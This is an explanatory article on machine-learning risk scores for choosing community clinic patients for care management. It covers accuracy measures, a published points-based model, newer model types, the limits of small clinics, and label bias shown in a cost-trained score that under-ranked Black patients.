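# Machine-Learning Risk Scores for Underserved Patients in Community Clinics: Fairness, Validation and Display

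## Community clinics, their patients and the purpose of risk scores

A community clinic is a primary care clinic that serves people whatever their ability to pay. In the United States, many are federally qualified health centers, which are usually non-profit, meet federal requirements and can receive federal grants towards the care of uninsured patients. Community clinics belong to the safety net, the clinics and hospitals that treat large numbers of uninsured, low-income and publicly insured patients. Some use risk scores, which are estimates of how likely a patient is to have a particular outcome, such as a hospital admission, within a set time. Clinics use these scores to decide which patients get help that the clinic cannot give to everyone. In a machine-learning score, a computer derives the estimate from patterns in past patients' records.

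In the United States, 1,356 grant-funded health center organisations treated 32,746,392 people in 2025, according to the *2025 Patient Characteristics Snapshot* from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that runs the health center programme. Among patients whose income the clinics had recorded, 68% lived at or below the federal poverty guideline and 90% at or below twice that level. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and its companion programme for children covered 48%, and 17% had no insurance. Another 170 "look-alike" organisations, which meet the same requirements but don't receive the grant, treated 1.65 million more people.

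Many of these patients are underserved, meaning they get less care than they need because of cost, insurance, distance, language, discrimination or unstable housing. *Community Health Center Patients, Financing, and Services* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that in 2025, 27% of patients were best served in a language other than English, 31% lived in rural areas, and 1.6 million were homeless. The share of patients without insurance was 27% at clinics in states that had not expanded Medicaid and 15% in states that had.

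Circumstances like these also affect what a clinic knows about a patient. *An Atlanta recovery center is using AI to connect with vulnerable patients* (Kayser, 2026) describes a small health center whose clinicians may each see up to 40 people a day at a homeless shelter. Some of those people know they take several medicines but cannot recall the names or doses, so staff search other organisations' records for the missing details. The center uses AI to write visit notes, not to score risk. Any risk score that a clinic computes from an incomplete record cannot account for the missing information.

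Care management is extra support for selected patients, such as outreach calls, care plans and help with social needs. It takes a lot of staff time, and clinics have little to spare. KFF counts nearly 321,000 full-time-equivalent workers at health centers in 2025, of whom 9% did supportive work, which works out to about one for every 1,100 patients. These workers handle transport and health education as well as case management. Most clinics also cannot simply hire more staff, since the national net margin was 1.1% of revenue in 2025 and negative the year before. In a national survey of health centers by the Commonwealth Fund (2024), a health care foundation, 55% offered complex care management. Axios' *Health centers face staff shortages, more patients* (2024) reported from the same survey that 70% did not have enough nurses, up from 54% in 2018. Clinics that did offer care management therefore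 had to ration it.

### From a list of patients to a phone call

Risk stratification means sorting a whole patient population by predicted risk so that a clinic can direct its help. *Risk Stratification* (2022), a guide from the National Association of Community Health Centers (NACHC), suggests four groups: highly complex, high-risk, rising-risk and low-risk. NACHC's *Models of Care* (2023) sets out different kinds of care for high-, rising- and low-risk patients.

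Clinics can score patients' risk without machine learning. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) publishes a short scoring tool, the *Risk-stratified care management rubric and algorithm*, for practices that have no population health software. It combines a patient's use of care, chronic disease, mental health and social circumstances into a score with three risk levels. People choose how much each item counts in a tool like this, whereas the weights in a machine-learning score are calculated from past patients' records, based on which combinations of items preceded the outcome.

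*Risk Stratification Field Example* (Ramirez, 2022) describes how one community clinic, Zufall Health Center, began sorting its patients by risk. A data analyst, a quality manager, the chief medical officer and lead physicians started with a list of all adult medical patients seen at least once in the past year. They checked that each record had a full list of diagnoses and medicines, along with details such as homelessness, lack of insurance and preferred language. Then they judged whether the team could produce its own high-risk report from the clinic's record system. The starting list matters because it left out adults who had not visited for more than a year, however ill they were, and later scoring could not identify them.

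A model's features are its inputs, such as age or last year's emergency visits, and its target is the outcome that developers train it to predict. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes a model at UC Davis Health, a Californian system with 70 outpatient clinics and care managers assigned to each primary care site. The model draws its features from medical records and insurance claims, and its target is an unplanned hospital admission or emergency visit in the next 12 months. To check the model, the researchers made predictions from patient data for the year to October 2021 and compared them with what happened to the same patients over the following year. The choice of target has large consequences. It caused the racial bias that researchers found in a widely used score trained to predict cost.

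Once every patient has a score, the clinic generally ranks patients from highest to lowest and sets a threshold, the score above which it flags a patient for review or help. Staff capacity often determines the threshold. If the nurses can take on 50 people, for example, the clinic sets it just below the fiftieth-highest score. A clinician then reviews the list of flagged patients, and a nurse or health worker contacts those who remain on it.

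*Implementing a hybrid approach to select patients for care management* studied a programme in which an algorithm used insurance claims to produce a preliminary list of possibly high-risk patients, and physicians and nurse care managers then decided whom to refer. Clinicians do not have to search the whole population, and being involved may make them readier to support the programme. They can remove patients who do not need care management, but they will not review patients the algorithm wrongly left out unless they can add names themselves.

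### How many clinics and hospitals use predictive scores

Hurlbert and Flowers (2025), in *Health Information Technology and Data Needs Assessment*, surveyed health centers in the summer of 2024 and found that 77% of those that answered the question used neither machine learning nor predictive models. But 91% saw identifying high-risk patients as an opportunity, and 65% called it a major one. 28% expected to adopt such models within a year, and another 36% within five.

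Money was the main obstacle. Of the respondents, 97% said the expense of the tools was a challenge, and 81% called it a major one. Nine in ten lacked staff or technical capacity to some degree, which is unsurprising given that the median health center had about two full-time-equivalent IT workers in 2023. Fewer than a third said they had the resources to evaluate a model.

The 77% is a rough figure. Only 23% of health centers responded, and they may differ from the rest in ways the published margin of error does not capture. Some may also use a risk score without thinking of it as a predictive model. In the same survey, 61% used an outside company's population health software to track quality of care, and such software can include a risk score. The figure is also becoming dated. Healthcare Dive reported in August 2025 that the health center association would run a new survey of AI use with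 the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit that writes guidelines for the sector.

Hospitals are well ahead of community clinics in using predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates, based on answers from 2,203 hospitals surveyed between April and October 2025, that 69% used predictive AI and 59% used AI to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up. Identifying these patients is the use closest to care management in a community clinic.

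Hospitals with more resources were more likely to use predictive AI. With other characteristics held equal, hospitals in a multi-hospital system were 24 percentage points more likely to use it than independent hospitals, and hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 6 points less likely than the rest. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reported a wider unadjusted gap for 2024, when 86% of system hospitals and 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems. ONC's overall figure for that year was 71%, but the survey question was worded differently and the analysis excluded "don't know" answers, so the 69% for 2025 is not evidence of a decline. A small standalone clinic has more in common with independent hospitals than with large systems, and it probably finds adoption no easier than they did.

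### Measuring a score: an invented clinic

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, 60 of whom will go into hospital next year, but nobody knows which 60. Staff have time to call 50 people, so they call the 50 with the highest risk scores. Over the next year, 15 of those 50 go into hospital.

| | Went into hospital | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (top 50) | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 45 | 905 | 950 |
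| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome. Here it is 15 out of 50, or 30%. If staff had picked 50 patients at random, they would have expected about three admissions, because 6% of all patients go into hospital. The score therefore did about five times better than chance, but most of the calls still went to people who would have stayed out of hospital anyway.

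Sensitivity is the share of patients who have the outcome that the score flagged beforehand. Here the score flagged 15 of the 60 patients who were later admitted, a sensitivity of 25%, and the other 45 got no call. Part of that shortfall comes from staffing, because with only 50 calls, even a perfect score could reach no more than 83% of the 60 patients.

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the score did not flag. Here it is 905 out of 940, or about 96%. Choosing the 50 patients at random would give about 95%, because the clinic flags few people and most patients stay out of hospital. High specificity for a rare outcome is therefore weak evidence that a vendor's score works.

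Moving the threshold usually improves either sensitivity or positive predictive value and worsens the other, even though the model stays the same. Suppose the clinic hires another nurse and calls 100 people instead of 50, and 9 of the additional 50 go into hospital. Sensitivity rises from 25% to 40%, since the calls now reach 24 of the 60 patients who go into hospital. Positive predictive value falls from 30% to 24%, because the added patients were lower on the list. A sensitivity quoted without its threshold is therefore hard to interpret. The right threshold depends on how the harm of missing someone compares with the cost of a call.

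Developers often prefer a measure that does not depend on the threshold, usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), also called the c-statistic. It is the chance that a random patient who has the outcome scored higher than a random patient who does not, with ties counted as half. In the invented clinic, pairing each of the 60 patients who went into hospital with each of the 940 who did not gives 56,400 pairs. If the patient who went into hospital had the higher score in 42,300 of them and there were no ties, the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

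*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a 2026 review of models for low-income Americans, found AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten predictive studies. The lowest came from a model that predicted patients' social needs, and the highest from a model that predicted gaps in recommended care among 14.2 million people on Medicaid. Comparing these AUROCs does not show which model is better, because some outcomes are much easier to predict than others.

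The AUROC also measures the ranking of all patients, while the clinic acts only on those at the top. A developer could improve the order of the patients ranked between 400th and 900th and report a higher AUROC without changing the 50 names on the nurse's list.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and the rate at which the outcome occurs. If a score is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% will have the outcome. A score can be well calibrated without ranking patients well by risk, and vice versa.

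Suppose the invented clinic's score was well calibrated, with an average predicted risk of 30% among the top 50 patients, and every patient's predicted risk was then halved. The order of the list would stay the same, so staff would call the same 50 people, and the positive predictive value, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC would not change. But the average prediction for those 50 would fall to 15%, which implies seven or eight admissions when 15 occurred. Across the whole clinic, the score would predict 30 admissions when 60 occurred. Conversely, if the score gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 6%, its predictions would match the clinic's overall rate but would be useless for choosing whom to call.

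A clinic that always calls its top 50 patients might never notice that the score halves their risks. It would notice if it used a fixed cut-off, such as calling everyone above 20%, because only patients whose true risk was above 40% would get a call. The error also does harm under a top-50 rule if it affects only some patients. If the score halves the risk of uninsured patients alone, an uninsured patient with a true risk of 30% appears at 15%, below an insured patient at 20%, and may lose a place on the list to someone at lower risk.

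## How a risk score is built from clinic records

Developers build a risk score using past patients whose outcomes they know. They calculate the weights from those patients' records from before the outcomes, then apply the weights to current patients' records.

One such score, simple enough to work through by hand, comes from NYC Health + Hospitals, New York's public hospital and clinic system and the largest safety-net system in the United States. *An All-Payer Risk Model for Super-Utilization in a Large Safety Net System* (Ziring, Gogia and colleagues, 2018) gives the full points table. More than half of the system's patients had been to an emergency room in the previous year, and 250 of them averaged at least a day a week in one. The team built the score to identify the heaviest users of hospital care a year in advance.

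### Two years of records

The team studied adults who had visited one of the system's hospitals, community health centers or nursing facilities in 2014, except those whose records showed they were pregnant or in jail during the study. The team used features from 2014 to predict whether a patient would spend ten or more days in the system's hospitals or emergency rooms in 2015. The same method would work for any other yes-or-no outcome.

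The two years must not overlap. If the features included a diagnosis from 2015, the score would do better in testing than it could in use, because staff who choose patients in January have only earlier records.

Among the patients used to build the score, 4.8% had ten or more such days in 2014, but only 2.9% did in 2015. So at least four in ten of the heaviest users in 2014 were no longer in that group in 2015. Some had presumably recovered, and others had died, moved or gone to a different hospital. A clinic that calls last year's heaviest users will make many of its calls to people whose hospital use is about to fall anyway.

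The team took visits, demographic details and missed appointments from administrative systems, and diagnoses from clinical records. They chose which features to try based on earlier research and clinical guidelines, then converted each one to a number. They coded a diagnosis as 1 if the record contained it and 0 if not, and grouped counts, such as the number of emergency visits, into bands. They used changes of zip code, changes of insurer and missed appointments as proxies for social circumstances that records describe poorly. Whether these proxies are fair inputs is an open question.

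Other developers include many more items and use an algorithm to determine which matter. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) grouped diagnoses and medicines into 388 categories and counted how often each appeared in the past year and in all the years before that, giving 776 numbers per patient. The five most influential features in its models all came from the past year. A one-year window like New York's therefore probably loses little information about patients who get regular care, but patients with no visits that year have almost no records to count.

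### Splitting the data and fitting the weights

The New York team randomly assigned 80% of the patients (643,475) to a development group and set the other 160,868 aside for validation. In the development group, 37.4% had no insurance.

A model fits the patients whose records were used to build it somewhat better than it fits other patients, because some patterns in any group arise by chance. Testing the model on the patients set aside gives a better estimate of its accuracy. But those patients came from the same hospitals in the same two years, so the test could not show how well the score would work in another city or after the hospitals changed how they recorded diagnoses.

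To find the weights, the team used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. *Population Health Management and Risk Stratification*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual form, which in plain notation is:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is one of the patient's features, and each b is that feature's weight, except b₀, the intercept, which sets the starting level for a patient with no risk features. The second line turns the sum, which can be any number, into a risk between 0 and 1. The computer searches for the weights that bring the predicted risks closest to the development patients' actual outcomes. Each weight acts on the odds, which are the chance that the outcome occurs divided by the chance that it doesn't. A weight of 0.69, for instance, doubles them.

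The team chose the final features by stepwise selection, in which software adds or removes one candidate at a time and keeps those that improve the fit. Race was statistically significant, but the team left it out because they doubted the recorded data. The final model's c-statistic (AUROC) was 0.86.

### Turning weights into points

A clinic without advanced software can still use a regression model if someone converts the weights into points that staff can add up. *A method to construct a points system to predict cardiovascular disease* sets out the steps, which come from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. Developers sort each feature into categories and choose a base category worth zero points. They then work out how far each of the other categories lies from the base in the regression, and divide that distance by a constant. For a yes-or-no feature,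 this comes down to:

points = b / B

Here b is the feature's weight and B is the constant. *Predicting the occurrence of major adverse cardiac events within 30 days*, a study of surgical patients, uses the smallest weight in the model as B, so the weakest feature is worth exactly one point. In an invented example, missed appointments have the smallest weight, 0.12, and schizophrenia has a weight of 0.92. Dividing by 0.12 gives 1 point and 7.7 points. These points match the New York table, where the smallest entry is also 1.0.

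The table below gives all the points, with a worked example in the last column. The example patient is a single man of 50 with schizophrenia who had three emergency visits and one short admission in 2014. He also missed two outpatient appointments, changed zip code once and changed payer twice.

| Item in the 2014 record | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 1–2: 2.4; 3–4: 5.7; 5 or more: 10.3 | 5.7 |
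| Hospital admissions | 1: 6.7; 2: 8.2; 3: 9.1; 4 or more: 11.3 | 6.7 |
| Ten or more hospital or emergency days | 3.9 | 0 |
| Marital status | Single, never married: 1.9; separated, widowed or divorced: 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Sex | Male: 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Age | 45–64: 2.6; 65–80: 6.1; 81 or over: 9.4 | 2.6 |
| Diagnoses | Schizophrenia: 7.7; chronic kidney disease: 5.6; sickle cell disease: 5.6; alcohol disorders: 4.2; substance disorders: 2.6; mood disorders: 1.7; asthma: 1.7; heart disease: 1.4; diabetes: 1.1 | 7.7 |
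| Two or more missed outpatient medicine visits | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Zip code changes | 1–2: 1.8; 3 or more: 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Payer changes | 1–2: 1.0; 3–4: 1.4; 5 or more: 2.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | **30.1** |

His score of 30.1 points does not mean a 30.1% risk. Another clinic could use the table to rank patients but could not calculate anyone's probability from it, because the table gives neither the intercept nor the value of one point.

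Converting records to points also loses some detail. Three emergency visits count the same as four, and a patient's score jumps by 3.5 points on their 65th birthday. UCSF's *Simplified heart risk guideline may miscalculate risk for millions* (2010) describes the same problem with the Framingham heart score, whose points version can put a patient in a different risk group from the full equation. The New York team kept one decimal place, which preserves more detail than rounding to whole numbers, as many points systems do.

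### Setting the threshold

The team defined high-risk patients as the top 1% by score. The validation group had about 1,600 such patients, and 44.8% of them had ten or more hospital or emergency days in 2015. That share, the positive predictive value, is about 15 times the overall rate of 2.9%. The high-risk patients averaged 1.5 admissions and 5.4 emergency visits that year, although about a quarter had neither.

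The sensitivity is much less impressive. If the outcome was as common in the validation group as in the development group, about 4,700 people in the validation group had it, and the top 1% included roughly 720 of them, or 15%. Even a perfect ranking could have put only about a third of them in the top 1%.

The team also found that as scores rose, emergency visits and admissions kept climbing while outpatient visits levelled off and then fell. Clinic staff who wait for the highest-risk patients to come to an appointment may therefore miss them, so outreach has to include patients who don't come in.

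### Insurance claims and patients without insurance

Traditional risk scores use claims, the bills that clinics and hospitals send to insurers. The advantage of claims is that they record a patient's care across different providers. In *Improving Models to Predict Care Utilization Using Machine Learning*, Kitchen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 350,463 members of Johns Hopkins health plans, whose claims covered treatment anywhere, not only at Johns Hopkins.

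Uninsured patients generate no insurance claims, so a score that relied on claims would have left out more than a third of the New York development group.

When patients change insurer, each insurer holds only the part of their history that it paid for. Kitchen and colleagues included anyone with at least one month of membership in each year, and they generally counted a condition as absent unless it appeared in a claim. Someone with diabetes and heart failure who joined in December might have no claims for either, and would then look healthy. Scores can therefore be too low for people who move in and out of cover, because their claims histories are short.

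Very simple scores can have the same weakness. Charlson, Wells and Hollenberg (2026), in *Charlson comorbidity health analytics*, calculate a score by adding up weights for 38 chronic conditions. They tested it on 27,190 people insured through Weill Cornell Medicine, so it's unclear how well it would work for patients without stable insurance.

The New York score is payer-agnostic, meaning it works the same way whoever pays for a patient's care, if anyone does. It uses the system's own records, which exist for every patient. It also uses changes of payer, which would leave gaps in claims data, as an input. Ziring and colleagues suggest that clinicians may accept such a score more readily because it covers all their patients.

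This approach misses care that patients receive outside the system. A man who spent 12 days in a private hospital in 2015 would count as not having the outcome, and admissions there in 2014 would add nothing to his points. Linking both kinds of data would help capture this care for insured patients. For uninsured patients, clinics would need visit records from other hospitals.

### Boosted trees and models trained on whole records

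A points table adds the same amount for a feature for every patient. Two missed appointments add 1.0 point for a man with schizophrenia or a man with asthma, even if they predict a much higher risk for one than for the other. Developers can add combinations of features, such as schizophrenia and missed appointments, to a regression by hand, but they have to think of them first.

Boosted trees find combinations of risk factors automatically. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone had more than two emergency visits and, if so, whether they have schizophrenia. Boosting builds many small trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. With so many trees, a nurse can no longer calculate the score by adding up points from a table.

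Kitchen and colleagues compared how well logistic regression and XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, predicted the following year's admissions and high costs from the same features. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Model for 30-Day Emergency Department Revisits* made a similar comparison at a hospital in a medically underserved area, using a form of regression that shrinks weak weights.

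Some newer models use the whole record instead of a list of features. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems. The model was called Comet in the paper and is now called Curiosity. The researchers turned each patient's history into a sequence of events, such as visits, diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, and trained the model to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. The training and test data covered 118 million patients. To estimate a risk, the model generates many possible futures for the patient. If 15 of 60 simulated years include an admission, the predicted risk is 25%.

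*CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reports results for an earlier whole-record model, CLMBR, on a public set of test problems called EHRSHOT. The AUROCs in the table are comparable only within a row.

| Study and outcome | Regression | Boosted trees | Whole-record model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen and colleagues: admission next year | 0.841 | 0.849 | – |
| Kitchen and colleagues: top 5% of costs next year | 0.886 | 0.891 | – |
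| *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Model for 30-Day Emergency Department Revisits* | 0.89 | 0.90 | – |
| *CEHR-XGPT*: readmission within 30 days | 0.751 | 0.741 | 0.810 |
| *CEHR-XGPT*: new diagnoses, average | 0.749 | 0.719 | 0.707 |

In the first three rows, boosted trees gained no more than about 0.01 over regression. In the EHRSHOT results, boosted trees did somewhat worse on the two outcomes in the table, but much better at predicting admission to intensive care (0.799 against 0.701) and long hospital stays (0.783 against 0.704). In *Correcting historical bias in machine learning predictions of healthcare utilization in India*, boosted trees and ordinary linear regression had nearly the same typical error in predicting a person's hospital admissions (0.4187 against 0.4189).

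However, AUROC can hide differences in how well models identify the patients a clinic would call. When Kitchen and colleagues tuned XGBoost to balance sensitivity against positive predictive value, it identified 30% of the patients with the highest costs, compared with 25% for regression. For admissions, regression had slightly higher sensitivity and positive predictive value than XGBoost tuned the same way.

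Regression does much worse when nobody has prepared its features. In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, Pollet and McDermott (2026) rebuilt 12 algorithms and tested them on two databases of hospital and intensive-care patients. Boosted trees using a huge set of features generated by an automated tool, nearly six million in one database, came first in every setting. Logistic regression on features from the same tool finished in the bottom three every time. Boosted trees with a small, hand-picked set of features did substantially worse than those with the large set.

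Kitchen and colleagues' features, by contrast, came from the Johns Hopkins ACG System, a commercial product built on years of work in grouping diagnoses and medicines sensibly. That may be why regression performed almost as well as the other methods. The comparison is only suggestive, because intensive care differs from a clinic's yearly planning in many other ways, but it implies that a clinic should worry about its features before its algorithm.

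The case for whole-record models is stronger for some outcomes than others. Epic's model reached an AUROC of 0.770 for readmission within 30 days, compared with 0.718 for the best model that Waxler and colleagues trained specifically for that task. It also better predicted how many emergency visits a patient would have in the next year, with an average error of 0.36 visits compared with 0.52. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports that another such model clearly beat boosted trees at predicting chronic disease. But Gao and colleagues found that simple counts generally outperformed CLMBR across eight outcomes. Pollet and McDermott found that newer designs did not consistently beat older ones.

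The Epic results need particular caution when applied to underserved patients. Waxler and colleagues included only adults with at least two face-to-face visits within a two-year period, to screen out people who got their main care elsewhere. That rule also excluded people who got hardly any care at all, so the published accuracy does not apply to them.

### What a small clinic can and cannot build

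The New York team estimated the 29 weights in the points table from a development group that included about 18,700 patients with the outcome. A clinic with 1,000 patients and the same 2.9% rate would have only 29 such patients, or one per weight, and the weights would be mostly noise. An average American health center has about 24,000 patients, and would have around 700 cases if all of them were adults and used hospitals as heavily as the New York patients did. That may be enough for a short regression model, but it is a small number for methods that search through thousands of combinations.

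Small patient numbers make it hard even to test a risk score. NACHC's *Risk Stratification Running Meeting Notes*, from 2022 and 2023, describe an attempt to validate a scoring tool that several health centers already used. One participant estimated that the project would need at least 1,000 patients from each site. Newer methods may help a little. TabPFN, one of the models that Gao and colleagues tested, was pretrained on millions of artificial datasets and doesn't need to be retrained for each clinic. Its developers reported that it outperformed boosted trees on small and medium-sized datasets.

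Missing records of care received elsewhere are probably the harder problem. Unlike NYC Health + Hospitals, most community clinics do not run their own hospitals and emergency rooms. If a clinic had no record of the example patient's emergency visits and admission, his score would drop from 30.1 points to 17.7. The clinic would also have no reliable target for the model to predict, because it would not know who went into hospital the following year. Large systems have this problem too. In the Epic data, about 42% of patients had records from more than one organisation.

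The NACHC notes describe several ways to get the missing hospital data. Heartland, one of the participants, asked patients about their hospital visits, but this was a large burden and had produced complete data for only 100 of the 400 people it aimed to cover. A regional health information exchange, which collects records from many providers, had admission data and looked like a better source. Claims were another option, although clinics usually keep them in a database separate from the record system.

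Some clinics have better information about patients' social circumstances than about their hospital use. One network in the NACHC project had social data on at least 95% of its patients. These data cannot easily replace hospital records. *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* used 13 social factors alone to predict hospital admission within a year among 17,857 adults in Florida, with an AUROC of only 0.671.

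Sharing a record system gives small clinics access to tools they could not build alone. Siouxland, a health center with patients in three Midwestern states, first ran its risk calculator in separate software. It then planned to move the calculator into a version of Epic hosted by OCHIN, a non-profit that supplies record systems to community clinics. Clinics that share a system can also pool their patient data to fit a model, if they agree on who may use the data. In the NACHC project, one network raised concerns about data security, and the organisers expected contracting to be the slowest step.

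Access to the newest models depends on the supplier. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reported in August that 20 organisations were validating Epic's Curiosity model and that Epic planned to release it in March 2027. Only organisations that contribute records to Epic's shared database will be able to use it.

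Much of a purchased score may also not be public. Only subscribers can see the full definitions of the ACG features, whereas anyone can check the New York table line by line. A clinic that cannot see what a score contains will struggle to tell whether missing hospital data has lowered a patient's score.

A clinic also cannot assume that a bought score will perform as well as one fitted to local patients. In an earlier study at the same health system, the ACG score as supplied had an AUROC of 0.761 for admission among 12,820 adults aged 21 to 64. Kitchen and colleagues got 0.841 when they refitted a logistic regression with ACG features to local data. Part of that difference comes from the patients, since nearly half of those in the later study were children, who are mostly easy to rank as low risk. Even so, the gap is ten times the later study's gain from replacing regression with XGBoost,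 and a clinic with too few patients to refit the score cannot close it alone.

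## What the score predicts: cost, admissions, illness or benefit

Clinics want a risk score to find the patients who most need help. Medical records have no entry for need, so developers train the model to predict something the records do contain. A score may estimate what a patient's care will cost next year, whether the patient will use a hospital, how ill the patient is now, or how much the patient would gain from care management.

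These often go together, because very ill people tend to cost more and to go into hospital more often. But they can also point to different people. Suppose a nurse at an invented clinic has time for one more patient and must choose among these four:

| Patient | Cost next year | Chance of admission | Chronic conditions | Fall in that chance if the nurse helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man on dialysis with a specialist team | $90,000 | 35% | 4 | 1 point |
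| Woman with schizophrenia who often visits the emergency room | $30,000 | 60% | 3 | 5 points |
| Uninsured man who sees a doctor once a year | $3,000 | 30% | 6 | 8 points |
| Woman new to insulin whose insurer has refused to pay for it | $8,000 | 25% | 2 | 15 points |

The man on dialysis ranks first by cost, the woman with schizophrenia by admissions, the uninsured man by illness, and the woman new to insulin by benefit. All the numbers in the table are assumed to be correct, so a more accurate model would not remove these differences, and the clinic has to decide which of the four measures to rank patients by.

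A target can also fit some groups worse than others. Label bias is error that arises when the recorded target, or label, measures the thing of interest less well in some groups than in others. Suppose developers use cost to stand in for need:

recorded cost = share of needed care received × cost of all needed care

If one group gets all the care it needs and another gets 75%, a patient in the second group who needs $10,000 of care will cost $7,500, and a perfect cost model will predict $7,500. A patient in the second group must therefore need about $13,300 of care, a third more, to get the same score as a patient in the first group who needs $10,000. More data and better algorithms cannot close this gap, because the model's cost predictions are already correct.

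### A cost score that was accurate and biased

The best-known example is a commercial score that health systems across the United States used to choose patients for care management. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the score's predictions with the later costs and health of primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The main sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

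The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. It was trained to predict total medical spending in the coming year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment in its care management programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital gave primary care doctors more information and asked them to consider enrolling the patients.

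The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, subsequent costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. Someone who checked the score only against cost would have found little wrong with it.

However, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. These measurements strengthen the finding because, unlike a count of conditions, they do not depend on what doctors have diagnosed.

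The discrepancy arises because less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less after adjusting for the specific conditions. Spending on them was lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Black patients still cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker, so a hospital that compared only average costs by race would have seen no sign that it was spending too little on them.

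Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine how much each cause contributed. They suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to appointments, even for patients with insurance, and that discrimination and distrust also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial in which Black patients, randomly assigned to Black or White doctors, accepted more preventive care from Black doctors.

### The simulated rise from 17.7% to 46.5%

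Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. To estimate what that share would be if the score did not favour healthier White patients, the researchers compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next White and Black patients were equally ill. By then, 46.5% of the group above the threshold was Black.

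That figure shows how far the score was from treating equally ill patients alike at the threshold, but it doesn't forecast what a better model would achieve. The swaps used patients' actual illness in the year the score was meant to predict, which nobody knows when choosing patients. They also ran in only one direction, so a very ill White patient below the threshold could not replace a healthier White patient above it.

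The retraining experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three new models on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The models used the same method, again left out race, and differed only in their target. "Avoidable costs" here means costs from emergency visits and hospital stays. The middle three columns show what share of each outcome came from patients at or above the 97th percentile.

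| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top-scoring group. This group accounted for noticeably less of total spending than the cost model's top group, but almost as much of the spending on emergencies and hospital stays, which care management mainly tries to reduce. A programme with that aim had little reason to choose total cost as its target.

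*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, reached a similar conclusion using a later method for choosing targets. Black and White patients in the high-risk group differed significantly when the target was total or avoidable costs, but not when it was chronic conditions.

### What doctors corrected

Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, so they could in principle have corrected the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that picking patients at random from each band of scores, in the same numbers as the programme enrolled, would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each band instead would have given 26.9%.

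The enrolled patients were also no sicker overall than patients picked at random from the same bands. They had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% for the random selection. Enrolment also depended on practice site and continuous insurance, so these numbers do not reflect doctors' decisions alone. Still, a clinic should not count on staff review to make up for a poor prediction target. Reviewers would do better with a separate measure of illness beside the cost score.

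The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer changed only the model's target, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. Part of that improvement is unsurprising because the new target included health, which the test measured. But the experiment showed that the manufacturer could reduce the bias without rebuilding the model or adding race to it.

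### Medicaid, rural and uninsured patients

Everyone in the main sample had insurance, 71.2% through commercial plans and 28.8% through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many community clinic patients have Medicaid or no insurance, so the $1,801 gap and the 46.5% figure do not apply directly to them.

There is direct evidence that the same mechanism operates in Medicaid. Wallace, Lollo and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization*, studied nearly two million Black and White people who had Medicaid throughout 2016 in three states. Among adults with similar demographics and diagnoses, annual spending was $413 lower for Black enrollees than for White enrollees. Prescription drugs accounted for more than half of the gap. The gap narrowed to $317 when the researchers compared people with the same usual source of care.

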